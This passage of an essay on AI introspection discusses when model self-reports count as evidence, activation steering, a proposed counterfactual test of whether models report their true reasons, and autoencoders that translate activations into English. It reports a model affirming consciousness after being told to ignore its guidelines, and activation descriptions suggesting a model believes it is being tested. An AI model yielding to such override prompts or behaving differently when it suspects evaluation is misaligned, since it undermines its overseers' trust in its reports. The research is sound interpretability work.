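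### When a report counts as evidence

Šekrst (2026), in *Who Put the I in AI?*, borrows two conditions from the philosophy of testimony. The reference condition requires that the "I" in a report refer to the system producing it. The causation condition requires that the reported state help produce the report. For example, you learn about today's weather from someone who tells you it is raining because the rain is part of why they spoke, but not from a recording of the same words, even if it happens to be raining.

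Šekrst tested small open models and counted phrases in their training data. "As an AI language model" never occurred in one collection of 383 billion tokens used for the first stage of training, but it occurred about 2,664 times per billion tokens in the example dialogues used to fine-tune OLMo 2. When asked plainly whether it was conscious, OLMo 2 said no in 23 of 25 replies, but when told to ignore its guidelines, it said yes in 19 of 25. Asked to write a diary as itself, it described a human day in 24 of 25 entries, with details such as birdsong and walks by the river.

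These results show where the wording came from, but people also learn their words for feelings from others. The more important question is whether anything besides training affects the report. Šekrst therefore accepts reports in trained wording if changing an internal state, while keeping the prompt the same, changes the report. Researchers must identify that state independently of the report, or they may find only the state that produces the words.

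Kim and colleagues built a direction by comparing activations for replies that claimed consciousness with activations for replies that denied it. Pushing a model along that direction changed what it said about consciousness, but this shows only that the tendency to make the claim leads to the claim. Lindsey's injections avoid this problem because the direction for "bread" came from a request to talk about bread, not from reports of thinking about it. Šekrst accepts them as genuine, though unreliable, cases of a report that depends on a state. Šekrst also mentions work by Gurnee and colleagues that swaps one concept for another, as another way to identify a state independently of the report.

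Šekrst also requires that a report stay the same when someone rewords the question or builds a false assumption into it. Failing this test is a reason for suspicion, but making it a necessary condition seems too strict. Prompt wording affects how often models detect injected thoughts, so the rule might exclude some of the best evidence of introspection. A model that gives in to leading questions may still give useful reports when the questions are neutral.

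### From states to reasons

A model could pass all these tests for reporting a state and still be unable to give its reasons. If it was representing "bread" internally, that may explain why it said "bread", but it isn't a reason for saying that word. To report a reason, the model has to name a consideration that affected its answer and show why it seemed to favour that answer. The report must also depend on that effect, or the model may only have guessed correctly.

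Researchers could test this with loan applications. Suppose an applicant has a low income and large debts, either of which is enough for the model to refuse, and the model refuses because of the income. Researchers then find the activations through which income affects the decision, without using the model's explanations. They block that effect while the model decides, so that it refuses because of the debts instead, and remove the block before asking the model why it refused.

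The application and the decision are now the same in both versions, and only the reason has changed. A model that explains itself by looking at the application again will probably say the same thing each time. One that has access to what moved it should switch from income to debts. A simple measure of this access is

$$D = P(\text{cites income} \mid \text{income moved it}) - P(\text{cites income} \mid \text{debts moved it})$$

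Suppose, with invented figures, that the model cites income in 90 of 100 refusals based on income and in 80 of 100 refusals based on debts. $D$ is only 0.1 because the model cites income nearly as often when income had no effect. Someone who looked only at the first group would miss this and think the model's explanations were excellent.

The model also has to connect the consideration with the answer, as Davidson's man does when he says he flipped the switch to light the room. If it only outputs "1945" when asked about the iPhone at Iwo Jima, that doesn't show whether it compared the dates or treats all questions about old wars as suspect.

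None of this requires the model to describe its activations, any more than the juror had to describe her neurons.

### Putting activations into English

Researchers might try to avoid relying on a model's own account by translating its activations directly. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic built natural language autoencoders to do this. Each has two parts, both adapted from the model under study. A verbaliser takes an activation $h$ from one layer and writes a short English description of it. A reconstructor tries to recover the activation from the description alone, producing $\hat h$. Training reduces the squared distance between the original and reconstructed activations, $\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2$.

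The usual score is the fraction of variance explained,

$$1 - \frac{\text{average of } \lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2}{\text{average of } \lVert h-\bar h\rVert^2}$$

where $\bar h$ is the average activation. A score of 1 means perfect recovery, and 0 means that the reconstructor did no better than always guessing the average. For three Claude models, the scores were about 0.6 to 0.8.

Šekrst and Geld argue that this score measures whether a description identifies an activation, not whether it explains what the activation does. Suppose a description has two parts: the activation responds to words such as "sorry" and "unfortunately", and the model is deciding to soften bad news. The first part may be enough to reconstruct the activation. The second could be false without lowering the score, as long as its wording didn't push the reconstruction away from the original.

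The score depends partly on whether the descriptions are true. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted individual claims from the descriptions, removing true ones harmed the reconstruction more than removing false ones did. But they tested only claims about the input text, not claims about the model's thinking. False claims on a related topic also helped more than unrelated ones, and training did not reduce the rate of invented details.

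The developers don't rely on the reconstruction score alone, and their other tests answer part of the objection. In one, Claude was planning to end a line of verse with "rabbit", according to a description of its activations. The developers changed the word to "mouse", turned both versions of the description back into activations, and steered Claude with the difference. Claude then ended the line with "mouse" about half the time. In another test, Claude ignored a tool's result and repeated its earlier answer. According to the description, it was using a stored answer. Attribution graphs confirmed this by providing evidence of where the answer had come from, which the reconstruction score couldn't provide.

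The tests are less convincing for descriptions that say Claude believes it is being tested. As expected, these descriptions became less common when the developers made prompts more realistic and more common when they steered Claude towards this awareness. Šekrst and Geld object that a state tracking only how artificial a prompt looks would behave the same way. Oddly formatted requests from real users might help distinguish the two, much as the field radio separated comparing dates from distrusting old wars. A test written to look exactly like an ordinary request might also help.

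The verbaliser is a separately trained copy that reads one stored activation after the fact, so even an accurate description from it would not be Claude's own report. Šekrst and Geld compare it to Carruthers's account of self-knowledge, in which a mind-reader interprets a state from outside.

They propose checking one clause at a time with the reconstructor. Researchers would edit the clause that says what a state does. If the reconstruction stayed the same, the score would not support that clause. If it changed, they could steer the model with the difference between the two reconstructions and see whether its behaviour changed as the clause implied. For the question about Ralph, they might change "the battle came before the phone" to "the battle came after the phone" and see whether the model withdrew its objection. A description that passed could serve as the independent identification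 that Šekrst's rule requires, and researchers could then see whether the model's own explanation changed with it.
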